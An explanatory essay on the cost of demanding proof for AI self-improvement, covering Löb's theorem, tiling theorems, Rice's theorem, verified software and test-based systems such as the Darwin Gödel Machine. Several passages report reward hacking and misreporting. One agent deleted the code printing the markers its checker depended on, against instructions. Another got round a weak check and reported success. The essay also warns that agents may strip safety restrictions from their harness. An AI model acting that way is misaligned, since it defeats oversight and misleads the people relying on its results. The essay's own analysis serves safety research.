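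### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent might not need certainty about its successor's conclusions. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

Self-reference still leads to a contradiction if an agent knows its own probabilities exactly. Let S be the sentence "the agent gives S a probability below 1". If the agent gives S a probability below 1, it knows this, so it is certain of S and should give it a probability of 1. If it gives S a probability of 1, it knows that S is false. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz showed in 2013 that the contradiction disappears if the agent knows its own probabilities only to within some margin, which can be arbitrarily small but not zero. A computer could not feasibly calculate the probabilities in their scheme. Yudkowsky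 and Herreshoff also noted that nobody had yet described an agent that uses the scheme to make decisions.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced in 2016, is at least computable. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revises those probabilities as it computes further. The probabilities work like prices in a betting market, and no efficiently computable betting strategy can win unlimited money from them. As Payor describes it, such a reasoner comes to trust its future self. If today's version learned that next year's version gives 90 percent to "this routine is correct", it would give the statement about 90 percent too.

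That trust develops only in the long run. Demski and colleagues warn that the reasoner's early probabilities can be almost anything, which is a problem if the early versions approve the first rewrites. Payor also questions whether the probabilities would be sensible on matters of safety. A reader had suggested accepting a successor when the chance of failure at each generation is small and shrinks fast enough for the total to stay small. Payor accepted the aim but asked why anyone should trust the probability distribution that produced those numbers.

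### An agent with no reason to change itself

Demski and colleagues use probabilities to prove a tiling theorem about motives. They say that one agent trusts another when, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. Their agent follows updateless decision theory, so it chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in.

One illustration of updateless decision theory involves a predictor who flips a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An ordinary decision-maker who sees heads keeps the $10. Before the flip, however, a commitment to pay is worth $45 on average (half of $100 minus half of $10), so such an agent has a reason to rewrite itself into one that pays. An updateless agent would pay anyway, so it has nothing to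 gain from the rewrite.

The main theorem states that this agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself. It rests on five assumptions:

- Limited Self-Modification: a modification fixes what the agent will do in one other situation, and it cannot trigger further modifications.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: forcing a later action by self-modification is worth exactly as much as taking that action anyway while only pretending to modify oneself.
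- Faith in Joint Argmax: if the agent assumes only that a later choice will come from the best pair of choices, its estimate of the result is at least as high as for the best pair it can name.
- Action Coordination: the later action that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it will follow its own decision rule.

Fairness implies that a modification is worth the same as some pair of ordinary actions, one now and one later, and so no more than the best such pair. The agent does at least as well, by the third assumption, if it chooses well now and leaves the later choice to its future self. The last two assumptions guarantee that its future self will make that choice without outside force. The result satisfies the Vingean principle because the agent reasons only about its rule and never needs to know what it will do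 later.

Action Coordination excludes some realistic situations. Suppose an agent has to choose between a red and a green button twice, without remembering its first choice. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and otherwise nothing. If it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its other press is red, then red is worth $4 on average and green only $2, so it presses red. The agent would have a good reason to modify itself so that it had to press green both times, because it would then earn $10.

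The paper describes Faith in Joint Argmax as a rather strong assumption, comparing it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. An agent with limited computing power may expect to make mistakes. If the best pair is worth 10, and the agent sees a 10 percent chance that its future self will blunder and get 4, it values the future choice at 9.4, so it would rather commit to the right choice now.

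Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches. The theorem is also of limited use for recursive self-improvement, because its agent has no reason to improve. The agent already knows how to choose the best action in every situation, so it would gain nothing from a faster search routine. An agent with no motive to change its goals could also still change them by accident, as in the example of Gandhi's pill.

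*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a 2026 paper, tries to extend the theorem to agents that make mistakes. It shows that if the estimate of a future choice falls short by ε, the agent prefers a modification by at most ε, because the later steps of the proof do not enlarge the error. For an agent that learns from repeated rounds, the average error tends to zero.

An agent's average error can tend to zero even if it occasionally makes large errors. Suppose the error is 1 on rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on up to a billion, and 0 on all the others. Over those billion rounds, the agent has ten bad rounds and an average error of one in a hundred million. But on each bad round the agent may prefer to modify itself, and if the change is permanent, it will affect every later round.

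The 2026 result also replaces one assumption with others. In its first version, what the agent does in one situation must carry no information about what it does in another. A second version replaces this requirement with a condition that the agent can verify itself, but the agent may then settle for a policy that is not the best. A third version needs neither condition, but the agent must try every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely. Such exploration is acceptable in a game but could be disastrous for a powerful AI, some of whose ordinary actions may be irreversible. In all three versions, a modification fixes only one decision, and the agent's way of learning stays the same. The paper leaves open what happens when the successor has a separate reasoning system, which is the case that most concerned Yudkowsky and Herreshoff.

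### Whether the obstacle is worth removing

The best reason not to try to get around Löb's theorem is that the designers can judge for themselves whether T is trustworthy. If they believe that T proves only true statements, they can install a checker that no successor may alter and let every successor act only on proofs that the checker accepts. The AI never has to prove that T is sound. Payor's revised program formalizes much the same idea. The successors would have to keep T and the checker forever, but an AI could become very powerful while one small part of it stayed fixed. Some researchers would prefer to work on such designs, at least for AIs that stop well short of superintelligence.

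Critics add that people make decisions without proof that their own reasoning is sound. Current AI systems do not reason in a formal theory, so a theorem about formal theories may have little relevance to them. Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber gave the gradual loss of trust as one reason for abandoning proof-based rewriting.

Defenders of the research reply that nobody has yet rewritten a human mind a billion times. A person who tried it with ordinary reasoning would probably either end up with different values or stop early for lack of confidence. The defenders also dislike treating self-modification as a special case, because it is hard to distinguish building a successor from building a separate machine or giving instructions to another program. If the fixed checker covers only changes to the AI's own code, the AI can act through a new machine that has no checker. If it covers everything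 the AI builds, the AI still faces the original problem of finding a general way to decide which other systems to trust.

An AI that pursues G also has no reason of its own to keep a checker if it cannot connect the checker's verdicts with G. Demski and colleagues want tiling theorems partly to make sure that an AI has no incentive to remove its safeguards. They hope that similar theorems will show when people can justifiably trust an AI and when an AI will let people correct it, but they concede that the theorems are a long way from practical advice. The logic has had some success in game theory, where programs that can read each other's source code can use Löb's theorem to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though each player is tempted to betray the other. Payor has since found ways for them to cooperate without the theorem.

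A developer who demands proof faces this obstacle only when the AI must approve a successor that will make further changes based on its own proofs, in a theory at least as strong as the AI's, and nobody outside the AI vouches for that theory. The obstacle does not affect a change that comes with its own proof. The customer program can install binary search today, because it already has the proof and needs no general theorem about T. Designers can also fix a checker in place and accept the limits this imposes. When the obstacle does arise, every known way around it gives something up, and none has come with a working system that redesigns itself.

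## Where the delay comes from and how large it might be

Demanding proof slows a project down, and MIRI expected the slowdown to be large. *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*, a 2013 summary of MIRI's views, includes a lemma titled "Large bounded extra difficulty of Friendliness". "Bounded" means that the extra work is finite, so a project can complete it. Part of the work is getting the goal system right, which takes a lot of cleverness. Another part, which MIRI thought was probably more important, is giving the rest of the AI a cleaner design, so that the AI's goals stay the same through a billion changes in a row.

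Needing a clean design would not put a careful project behind if every project needed one. MIRI expected that any AI smart enough to modify itself cleanly would do so, whatever its goals. But an intelligence explosion might start with a much less capable AI, such as one that rewrites itself with genetic algorithms and preserves no particular goals. The careful project may then have to make its AI better at self-modification than the least capable AI that could start an explosion, while its rival can stop at that level.

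The size of the gap depends on how capable an AI must be to start an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, looked for lower and upper limits on this capability. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, by trying roughly 10^30 to 10^40 organisms. An AI could be much worse at design than a computer scientist and still improve on natural selection, because it could search more efficiently and use each improvement immediately in its next search. For the upper limit, an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, thinking faster and along more lines at once than any human designer, would surely start an explosion if any AI could. Yudkowsky's estimate was in the middle, well above an improved compiler and well below the fast von Neumann.

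If the threshold for useful self-improvement is low, there is a wide gap between reaching it and being able to write the proofs, since an AI that designs only slightly better than natural selection cannot prove theorems about its own code. But Yudkowsky also considered that an AI might be no help in designing AIs until it can do computer science about as well as people can, just as mice would probably do no better than chance at modifying mice. Human programmers would then have to bring every project's AI up to that level, and an AI that reached it could probably write proofs too, so requiring proofs would delay the careful project much less.

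Yudkowsky expected careful projects to keep certain kinds of self-improvement switched off until the AI can prove its changes correct. In a footnote, he wrote, without giving figures, that this probably implies "a large added delay" and a significant handicap, even for a project with more hardware or smarter researchers than its competitors.

### Work that extra people cannot speed up

MIRI doubted that more money and staff would be enough to make up for the delay, because much of the work was still foundational. Nobody could describe how to achieve stable self-improvement, even with infinite computing power. MIRI thought that bringing together the smartest researchers might matter more than owning supercomputers.

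Yudkowsky's *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013) explains why he thought extra resources favour careless developers. He believed the most likely reason for failing to build a Friendly AI in time was the problem's "total serial research depth", the length of the longest chain of results in which each depends on the one before. A theory of stable self-improvement seemed to him to need mathematical insights that build on one another in this way. A careless rival can cobble an AI together from many pieces that different people can build at the same time, and probably gains more from raw computing power.

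In an invented example, a careful project and its rival each need 1,000 person-years of work. The rival can divide all of it among its staff. The careful project can divide all but ten person-years, which one person has to spend working through a chain of ideas in order. With 100 people each, both projects take about ten years. With 1,000 people each, the rival finishes in one year and the careful project still takes ten.

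Yudkowsky concluded that slower economic growth might be good news, because it would delay careless projects more than careful ones. A commenter objected that the effect depends on why growth is slow. A cold war between China and the United States, for example, would slow the economy but speed up research with military uses. Yudkowsky's underlying claim about serial work is only his impression of the two kinds of research, and he offered no measurements.

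Using AIs as researchers could change the length of the delay. Running each copy of an AI faster would shorten the time needed to work through the chain of ideas, but running more copies would not, just as hiring more people would not. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that AI will make most areas of capabilities research ten times faster before it does the same for safety research. It argues that capabilities research has clearer feedback and depends more on engineering than on new insights. The forecast is based on about a week of thought and a model with high uncertainty. It also fits some kinds of safety work less well than others. A proof checker gives perfectly clear feedback, so AI may make it easier to find proofs long before it makes it easier to work out what to prove.

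### Three costs

A developer who demands proof therefore pays in three ways:

- **A cleaner design.** Before self-improvement begins, the designers have to write the specification and the axioms, and choose an architecture that they can prove things about. This is a one-off delay.
- **Time to find each proof.** Every change has to wait for its proof, which slows improvement for as long as the AI keeps changing. This is a rate handicap.
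- **Good changes forgone.** The AI has to do without any improvement that it cannot prove, so it gains less from the same amount of searching. This is also a rate handicap.

If a project starts a year late because of its cleaner design but then improves as fast as its rival, it is still a year behind after a thousand changes. The gap grows with every change if the project improves more slowly than its rival.

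Faster computers and better provers can reduce the time spent on proofs. Forgone changes are harder to deal with, because some are mathematically unavoidable.

### Why some good changes have no proof

The guarantee comes from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program computes, and that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always stop with a correct answer about whether the program has it.

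To see why in the case of the customer program, suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether it finds every name on a sorted list. For any program M, we could write a new program that runs M and then does a binary search. The new program finds every name if M stops, and finds nothing if M runs forever. The checker could therefore determine whether M stops, but Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

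*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of reasoning to an AI that proposes changes to itself. An automated gate V receives the current program p and a proposed successor q, and always stops with a decision to accept or reject. The paper's example uses a very simple score J, which is 1 if a program stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. The gate is sound if it accepts only successors with a higher score than p, and complete if it accepts all of them.

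Their first theorem states that no gate can be both. The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose that V is sound and complete. Let p be a program that outputs 0 on the input 0, so that J(p) = 0.
2. Write a program q that runs V on the pair (p, q). If V accepts, q outputs 0. If V rejects, q outputs 1. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can use its own code in this way, and q always stops because V does.
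3. If V accepts q, then J(q) = 0. The successor is no better than p, so V is not sound.
4. If V rejects q, then J(q) = 1. V has turned away a real improvement, so V is not complete.

The program q is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it. The same construction works for any score that depends only on what a program computes and ranks at least one program above another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem once p is fixed. Their proof adds a concrete counterexample, a program that defeats the gate by predicting its decision. They see this as a formal counterpart of an AI that learns what its reviewer approves of and works towards that instead of the intended goal.

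A sound gate has to reject q, so the developer loses the improvement. This loss matters little, because nobody wants a successor that behaves well only if they reject it.

The gate's job could be made easier in several ways, but Moser and colleagues show that none of the following gets around the problem:

- **Searching instead of judging.** The gate might only have to pick out one improvement from a list of proposals whenever the list contains one, and it might even get to read the program that generates the list. Let the list consist of a troublemaker followed by endless copies of p. The troublemaker outputs 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 if not. A searcher that picks it gets no improvement, and neither does one that picks a copy of p. A searcher that picks nothing has missed the troublemaker, which would have been an improvement.
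- **Flipping coins.** A gate might use random numbers and be wrong at most a third of the time on every pair. If it always stops, it has only finitely many possible sequences of coin flips on each pair. An ordinary program could run through them all, calculate the chance of acceptance, and accept whenever it is at least a half. That program would be sound and complete, which the first theorem rules out.
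- **Hiding the gate.** An AI that cannot see the gate's code may be unable to write the troublemaker, but the troublemaker still exists. The AI might also learn to predict the gate from its past decisions.

A gate that consults a person falls outside the theorems, because it is no longer a fixed procedure that a computer can carry out.

### Using only what can be proved

A gate that demands proof accepts only true improvements if its axioms are true, but it cannot accept all of them. By going through all possible proofs in order of length, a program could list every case in which the gate would let a program q replace a program p, but no program can list every true improvement. Showing that q scores higher than p requires showing that p fails, and p may fail by running forever, which no general method can confirm. Moser and colleagues conclude that every gate of this kind, including the Gödel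 machine's, misses infinitely many improvements.

Missing infinitely many improvements need not slow an AI down much, since a gate that missed only one improvement in a million would still miss infinitely many. Many of those misses would be easy to avoid in practice. If the current program gives a wrong answer on the input 0, its failure is already clear, and a successor can prove that it scores higher by running and outputting 1. The theorems show that some good changes have no proof, but not whether the share that do is 99 percent or 1 percent.

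Yudkowsky answered arguments from Rice's theorem by saying that an AI can limit itself to changes it can prove correct, and he used chip design as an example. *Self-improvement races*, a post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, cites this reply from an exchange between him and Mark Waser. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, makes a similar point with a program whose behavior is easy to predict, since it only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) argue that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but that people can construct an unlimited number of provably aligned models from a finite set of operations already proved aligned.

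The reply shows that proof-based self-improvement is possible, but it can be slower. CLR points out that the changes that probably work include all those that provably work and others besides, so an AI that takes risks has more options and can improve faster. The post also cites Stephen Wolfram's conjecture that people can find out how most complex systems behave only by running them. If that is right, a careful developer must stick to unusually simple designs, which may exclude some of the best ones.

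### Keeping score within a time limit

Developers can avoid the impossibility results by measuring something easier. Moser and colleagues define a bounded score, which counts only what a program does in its first T steps. They also limit the number of proposals and the time to generate each one. A searcher can then run every proposal and return the first that scores higher than the current program. This searcher always stops, and by the bounded score it never picks a successor that is no better and never misses an improvement within its budget. The troublemaker no longer works because it would have to run the searcher to predict it. That takes more than T steps, so the troublemaker runs out of time and scores 0.

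The same method can evaluate an AI that interacts with an environment if the AI also has finitely many possible actions and observations, a fixed number of turns, and a limit on computation per turn. The probabilities and rewards must be fractions that the searcher can calculate exactly. Even then, the calculation may be far too large to carry out. With ten possible observations per turn and 20 turns, the searcher might have to evaluate 10^20 histories.

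More worryingly, the bounded score can rise while the true score falls. Moser and colleagues prove this with a chain of updates, shown here for ten tasks. The first program solves every task but takes longer than the time limit. Each update makes one more task fast and gets one more task wrong.

| Round | Right and fast | Right but too slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
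| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

By its own measure the gate works perfectly, yet every update it accepts makes the program worse, and it accepts them all. Nothing in the chain tries to deceive the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss here. They leave open how far the scores can drift apart if the AI adapts to the schedule of these evaluations.

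A proof requirement could have stopped the chain at the first update. If the specification requires a successor to solve every task its predecessor solves, however long it takes, the round 1 program does not meet it, because it fails a task that the round 0 program solves.

### An illustration of the rate handicap

A simple formula shows how the two rate handicaps combine. All the numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose that finding and trying out a change takes time t, and that checking it for a proof takes a further time v. A share a of the good changes turns out to be provable. In a period of length L, the rival tries L/t changes and the careful project tries L/(t + v). The same fraction of these changes is good for both, but the careful project can adopt only the share a. Its rate of improvement, relative to the rival's, is therefore

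at / (t + v)

If checking takes as long as trying (v = t) and half of the good changes are provable (a = 0.5), the relative rate is 0.25, so the careful project needs 96 months to make the progress its rival makes in 24.

| Checking time | Share of good changes provable | Relative rate | Time to match a rival's 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times the trial time | 50% | 0.05 | 480 months |
| Equal to the trial time | 50% | 0.25 | 96 months |
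| A tenth of the trial time | 50% | 0.45 | 53 months |
| No time at all | 50% | 0.5 | 48 months |
| Equal to the trial time | 90% | 0.45 | 53 months |
| A tenth of the trial time | 90% | 0.82 | 29 months |

Faster proofs help a great deal at first, but if half of the good changes have no proof, the careful project moves at half the rival's speed even when proofs are instant. Any one-off delay adds to these times.

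The careful project can save time by testing changes first and looking for proofs only for those that pass. Suppose that one change in ten is good and the tests reject all the others. With v = t and a = 0.5, the project then needs about 53 months instead of 96, because it attempts only a tenth as many proofs.

The formula gives every good change equal value. The careful project will fall much further behind than the table shows if the provable half consists mainly of small speed gains and the other half includes the new architectures. It will fall less far behind if the unprovable changes are mostly minor.

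The delay also depends on whether proofs get faster as the AI improves. Suppose that a rival's first change takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so that ten changes take about 24 months. A careful project finds the same changes at the same speed and can prove all of them, but each proof takes a month, so it needs about 34 months. The rival's tenth change takes about 17 hours, while the careful project's takes over a month, because the proofs have stopped it from accelerating. If the proof times had halved as well, the ratio between the two projects' times would have stayed constant.

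### What proofs have cost

The best historical evidence on how much work proofs take comes from verified software. The usual example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system. According to *HybridProver* (2025), the seL4 team needed 30 person-years to verify 8,700 lines of C code with Isabelle, a program for writing and checking proofs, or about 290 lines per person-year. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) puts the supporting proofs at roughly 200,000 lines, which engineers have had to maintain and extend as the kernel changed. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) notes that CompCert, a verified C compiler, has been in development for roughly 20 years. The paper attributes the rarity of verified software more to the work of writing proofs by hand than to any limitation of the theory.

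At that rate, proving an AI's rewrite of 3,000 lines of its own code would take about ten person-years of human work. But AI systems have recently made proofs much less laborious. Earlier AI provers followed a fixed strategy designed by researchers, and one such system, described in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, had a success rate of 53.88 percent. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* found that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which decide for themselves how to build a proof, get better results.

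Researchers have also used coding agents to verify whole systems. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes a proof about xv6, a small operating system kernel, that covers the exact bytes of the compiled kernel. The proof implies that if a user types the command to print "hello world", the system can print only that or one of a few permitted error messages. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a small JavaScript engine that writes new machine code for itself while a program is running, and a proof that the engine never crashes on any input. The proof covers all the machine code that the engine could generate.

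| System | Code | Proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, by hand | 8,700 lines | about 200,000 lines | 30 person-years |
| xv6, with AI agents | 6,657 lines | about 1.6 million lines | 102 days |
| SafeJIT, with AI agents | about 6,500 lines | 485,000 lines | four weeks |

Two researchers wrote the xv6 paper. If both worked on nothing else for the 102 days, they verified about 12,000 lines per person-year, roughly 40 times the rate for seL4. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified, estimates that the cost of this kind of assurance fell by a factor of 20 to 40.

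These comparisons are rough because the projects proved different things. The seL4 proofs connect the code to a description of what the kernel should do. SafeJIT's theorem only rules out crashes and similar faults, so an engine that calculated 2 + 2 = 5 could still satisfy it. The xv6 theorem does not guarantee that the system ever prints anything, or that one program cannot leak data to another. The agents also had expert help. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the proof in detail and wrote prompts totaling about three times the length of their paper. Ebner guided SafeJIT alone and had not yet released its proofs. An AI agent wrote the report on it.

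A developer of self-improving AI would care most about the effort needed to prove one change at a time. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) comes closest to this situation, because its agents search for a faster version of a program together with a proof that it is equivalent to the old one. A careful version of the customer program would have adopted binary search this way. The agents succeeded with some substantial rewrites, such as changing the order of a computation.

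Proofs take extra time even with AI agents. *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (2026) compares two ways to make a compiler's optimisations trustworthy. A verified optimisation comes with a proof that it is correct for every program. In credible compilation, the compiler produces evidence each time it runs that the particular result is correct, and a checker confirms it. Agents took significantly longer to develop the verified optimisations because of the proofs. But neither kind needed a human audit of the code, which can be very expensive. A careful developer might therefore make up some of the time spent on proofs relative to a rival that has people review its changes.

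Making proofs easier to produce does not make the specification easier to get right. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes a piece of encryption software that was correct for only one choice of settings, and another that derived its keys with parts in the wrong order. Both passed every proof because nobody had specified the property that failed. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success. The axioms can also be wrong. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in xv6 and another in the formal description of the processor on which their proof relies.

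### Neural networks

None of these proofs is about a large neural network, the main part of a modern AI system. Such a network consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network performs well. Proofs about it are much harder than proofs about a kernel, for several reasons.

The goals a developer wants an AI to keep usually have no formal specification. A kernel's manual explains what each command should do, and programmers can turn that into a formal statement, but nobody knows how to write one for "answers honestly" or "does not help poisoners". *HybridProver*, like most work on AI provers, deals only with cases where a formal specification already exists.

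A network also lacks the parts that make long proofs manageable. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could reason about one kernel function at a time because programmers had given each function a job. Training does not assign jobs to groups of weights in advance, so a prover does not know what to prove about each group. Checking every case individually is infeasible. In a common design, each unit is either off or passes on a number, so a network with only 300 units has up to 2^300 combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10^90. Provers can rule out many combinations at once, which works for small networks and narrow properties, but large networks have far more units.

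Retraining adds to the delay because even one step of training typically changes nearly all the weights, so a proof about the old weights may have to be redone from the beginning. By contrast, when a programmer changes one function in a kernel, most of the proofs about the other functions still hold.

The share of good changes that an AI can prove is therefore likely to depend on which part of the system it changes. The share might be high for the ordinary software that runs a network, where "same answers, but faster" is a clear specification, but it is close to zero for most changes to what the network has learned. If 70 percent of a rival's good changes came from retraining and a careful project could prove none of those, the project would need at least 80 months to match 24 months of the rival's progress, even if its proofs took no time. To avoid that delay, the project would have to build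 its AI on a different architecture, and nobody has shown that any architecture is both as capable as a neural network and easy to prove things about.

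## Self-improvement accepted on tests instead of proof

A developer who doesn't require proof can let an AI rewrite itself today. The AI proposes a change, tries it on some tasks and keeps it if the results look good. Several research groups have built systems that work roughly this way. Many of these systems leave the neural network unchanged and modify its harness, the ordinary code around the network that contains its instructions and tools and sets the order of its steps.

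### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites its own code but dropped the requirement to prove that each change is beneficial. They considered such proof impossible in practice for most changes. A new tool for running tests, for example, might help a coding agent in one setup and hinder it in another.

Their system begins with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The model's weights never change. This agent is the first entry in an archive, and each round then has four steps:

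1. The system picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few working offspring.
2. A second language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes the improvement in a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

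This acceptance rule is very loose. An agent that scores worse than its parent still enters the archive, and its score only affects how often the system picks it as a parent. The chance of being picked is proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is its number of working offspring. An agent that solves half the tasks starts with a weight of 0.5, and one that solves a fifth starts with about 0.05. Once the better agent has nine working offspring, the two are about equally likely to become the next parent.

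Zhang and colleagues wanted a loose rule for accepting changes because a bad change can lead to a good one. In their main run, two ancestors of the winning agent scored lower than their own parents. A rule that accepted only higher scores would have cut off the line that led to the winner.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, up from 20 percent for the first agent. The best human-designed open-source agent with results confirmed by the benchmark's maintainers solved 51 percent of the same tasks. The system's improvements were sensible but modest. It learned to replace a piece of text without overwriting the whole file, to retry when an attempt produced nothing useful, and to have another model choose the best of several attempts.

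Zhang and colleagues also ran weaker versions of the system, on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a set of smaller exercises in several programming languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modify the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keep only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
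| First agent, unmodified | 20.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement. In that version the agents never get better at making changes, yet the SWE-bench score still rises by 19 points. Getting better at making changes accounts for the other 11 points, or about a third of the total gain, which is a real effect but far from an intelligence explosion.

The Polyglot scores also show how tests can overstate a system's improvement when the system uses them for selection. The score rose by 24 percentage points on the 50 tasks that guided the search but by 16.5 on the full benchmark, from 14.2 to 30.7 percent, which is almost a third less.

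Some of the improvements carried over to other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, the agent from the SWE-bench run solved 59.5 percent of the tasks, while the first agent solved 19 percent. But the agent from the Polyglot run, which used o3-mini, raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score only from 32.0 to 33.3 percent.

The SWE-bench run made only 80 changes over about two weeks and cost about $22,000, or $275 per round. Yudkowsky's argument about repeated risk concerned a billion changes, so a successful run of this length is little evidence against it.

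### An agent that deleted the evidence

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in the language model. In very long conversations, the model sometimes wrote out the results of a tool it had never run, such as a list of passed tests. To catch this, the agent's code printed special markers whenever it used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. Each agent received a score between 0 and 2.

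One agent legitimately scored 1.67 by detecting invented results and removing them. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that printed the markers the checker relied on, although it had been instructed not to change them. The researchers had hidden the checker from the agents because they had found that gaming was more frequent when agents could see it. Hiding it did not prevent gaming here because the agents could still edit the code that printed the markers.

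Requiring proof alone would not have prevented this. If the specification had been "no markers appear in the model's text", the cheating agent would have met it, and somebody could have proved that it did. The designers needed either a better specification or a checker the agent could not affect.

Later developers have mostly tried to put the checker out of the agent's reach. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that an agent may remove safety restrictions from its harness or obtain the answers directly. Its safeguards, which include isolated sandboxes and a scan for cheating, are all in parts the agent cannot modify. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes AIDE², a system that keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation.

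Other designs let part of the test change. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewer agent evolves together with the coding agent, but the full benchmark still comes after the reviewer's verdict. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) lets a system edit its local evaluator only when the evaluator's output conflicts with real-world results. This condition seems reasonable, provided that the system cannot influence those results.

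A checker that the system cannot alter can still miss a problem if an update changes several things at once. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) argues that safety analysis has to track each lasting change separately, even when the system accepts several of them together as a single update.

### Judging agents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that an agent that fixes bugs well is also good at improving itself. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a mismatch between these abilities. Their system rates an agent by the benchmark scores of all its descendants.

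They also prove that, under certain assumptions, a system given the true value of this measure for each agent's clade could make the same decisions as the original Gödel machine, which requires proof. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a survey of 31 works on harnesses and self-improving agents, calls the assumptions reasonable. But a real system can only estimate the value from the descendants produced so far, and the theorem does not guarantee that the estimate is good. Even a perfect estimate would concern only benchmark scores, so it would not protect any property that the benchmark leaves out.

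*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 56.7 percent on a sample of 60 SWE-bench tasks and that a 2026 system scored 78.3 percent. The two systems used different language models, so much of the difference may have nothing to do with how the systems choose changes.

*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine. In the original system, people wrote the procedure that turns a failed task into a proposed improvement, and agents could not alter it. The extended version applies the method to tasks other than coding and lets agents rewrite that procedure. This removes a bottleneck but leaves fewer fixed parts for people to examine once and then rely on.

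### Statistical confidence instead of proof

None of these systems limits the chance of adopting a bad change. A score on 60 tasks can easily be six points too high or too low by luck, so many apparent improvements will not be real. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test that becomes stricter over time.

Once the system has chosen a candidate, it freezes both the candidate and the current version and runs them on the same freshly drawn tasks. It adopts the candidate only if the results would be very unlikely for a candidate that was no better. For the kth test, the chance of wrongly accepting such a candidate is at most

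δ / (k(k + 1))

where δ is a total risk that the designers choose in advance. If δ is 5 percent, the limit is 2.5 percent for the first test, 0.83 percent for the second and 0.42 percent for the third. These limits add up to δ however many tests follow. The chance of ever adopting a change that doesn't raise the average score is therefore at most 5 percent, even over infinitely many changes.

This partly answers Yudkowsky's argument about repeated risk, because the designers demand more evidence for each successive change, which shrinks the risk it adds. The extra evidence requires surprisingly little additional testing. With one of the tests Wu and colleagues describe, the numbers below are enough to give a real improvement of one percentage point a 90 percent chance of acceptance. In each pair, both versions attempt the same task.

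| Test | Allowed chance of error | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.5% | 236,000 |
| Thousandth | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 631,000 |
| Millionth | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 995,000 |
| Billionth | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.34 million |

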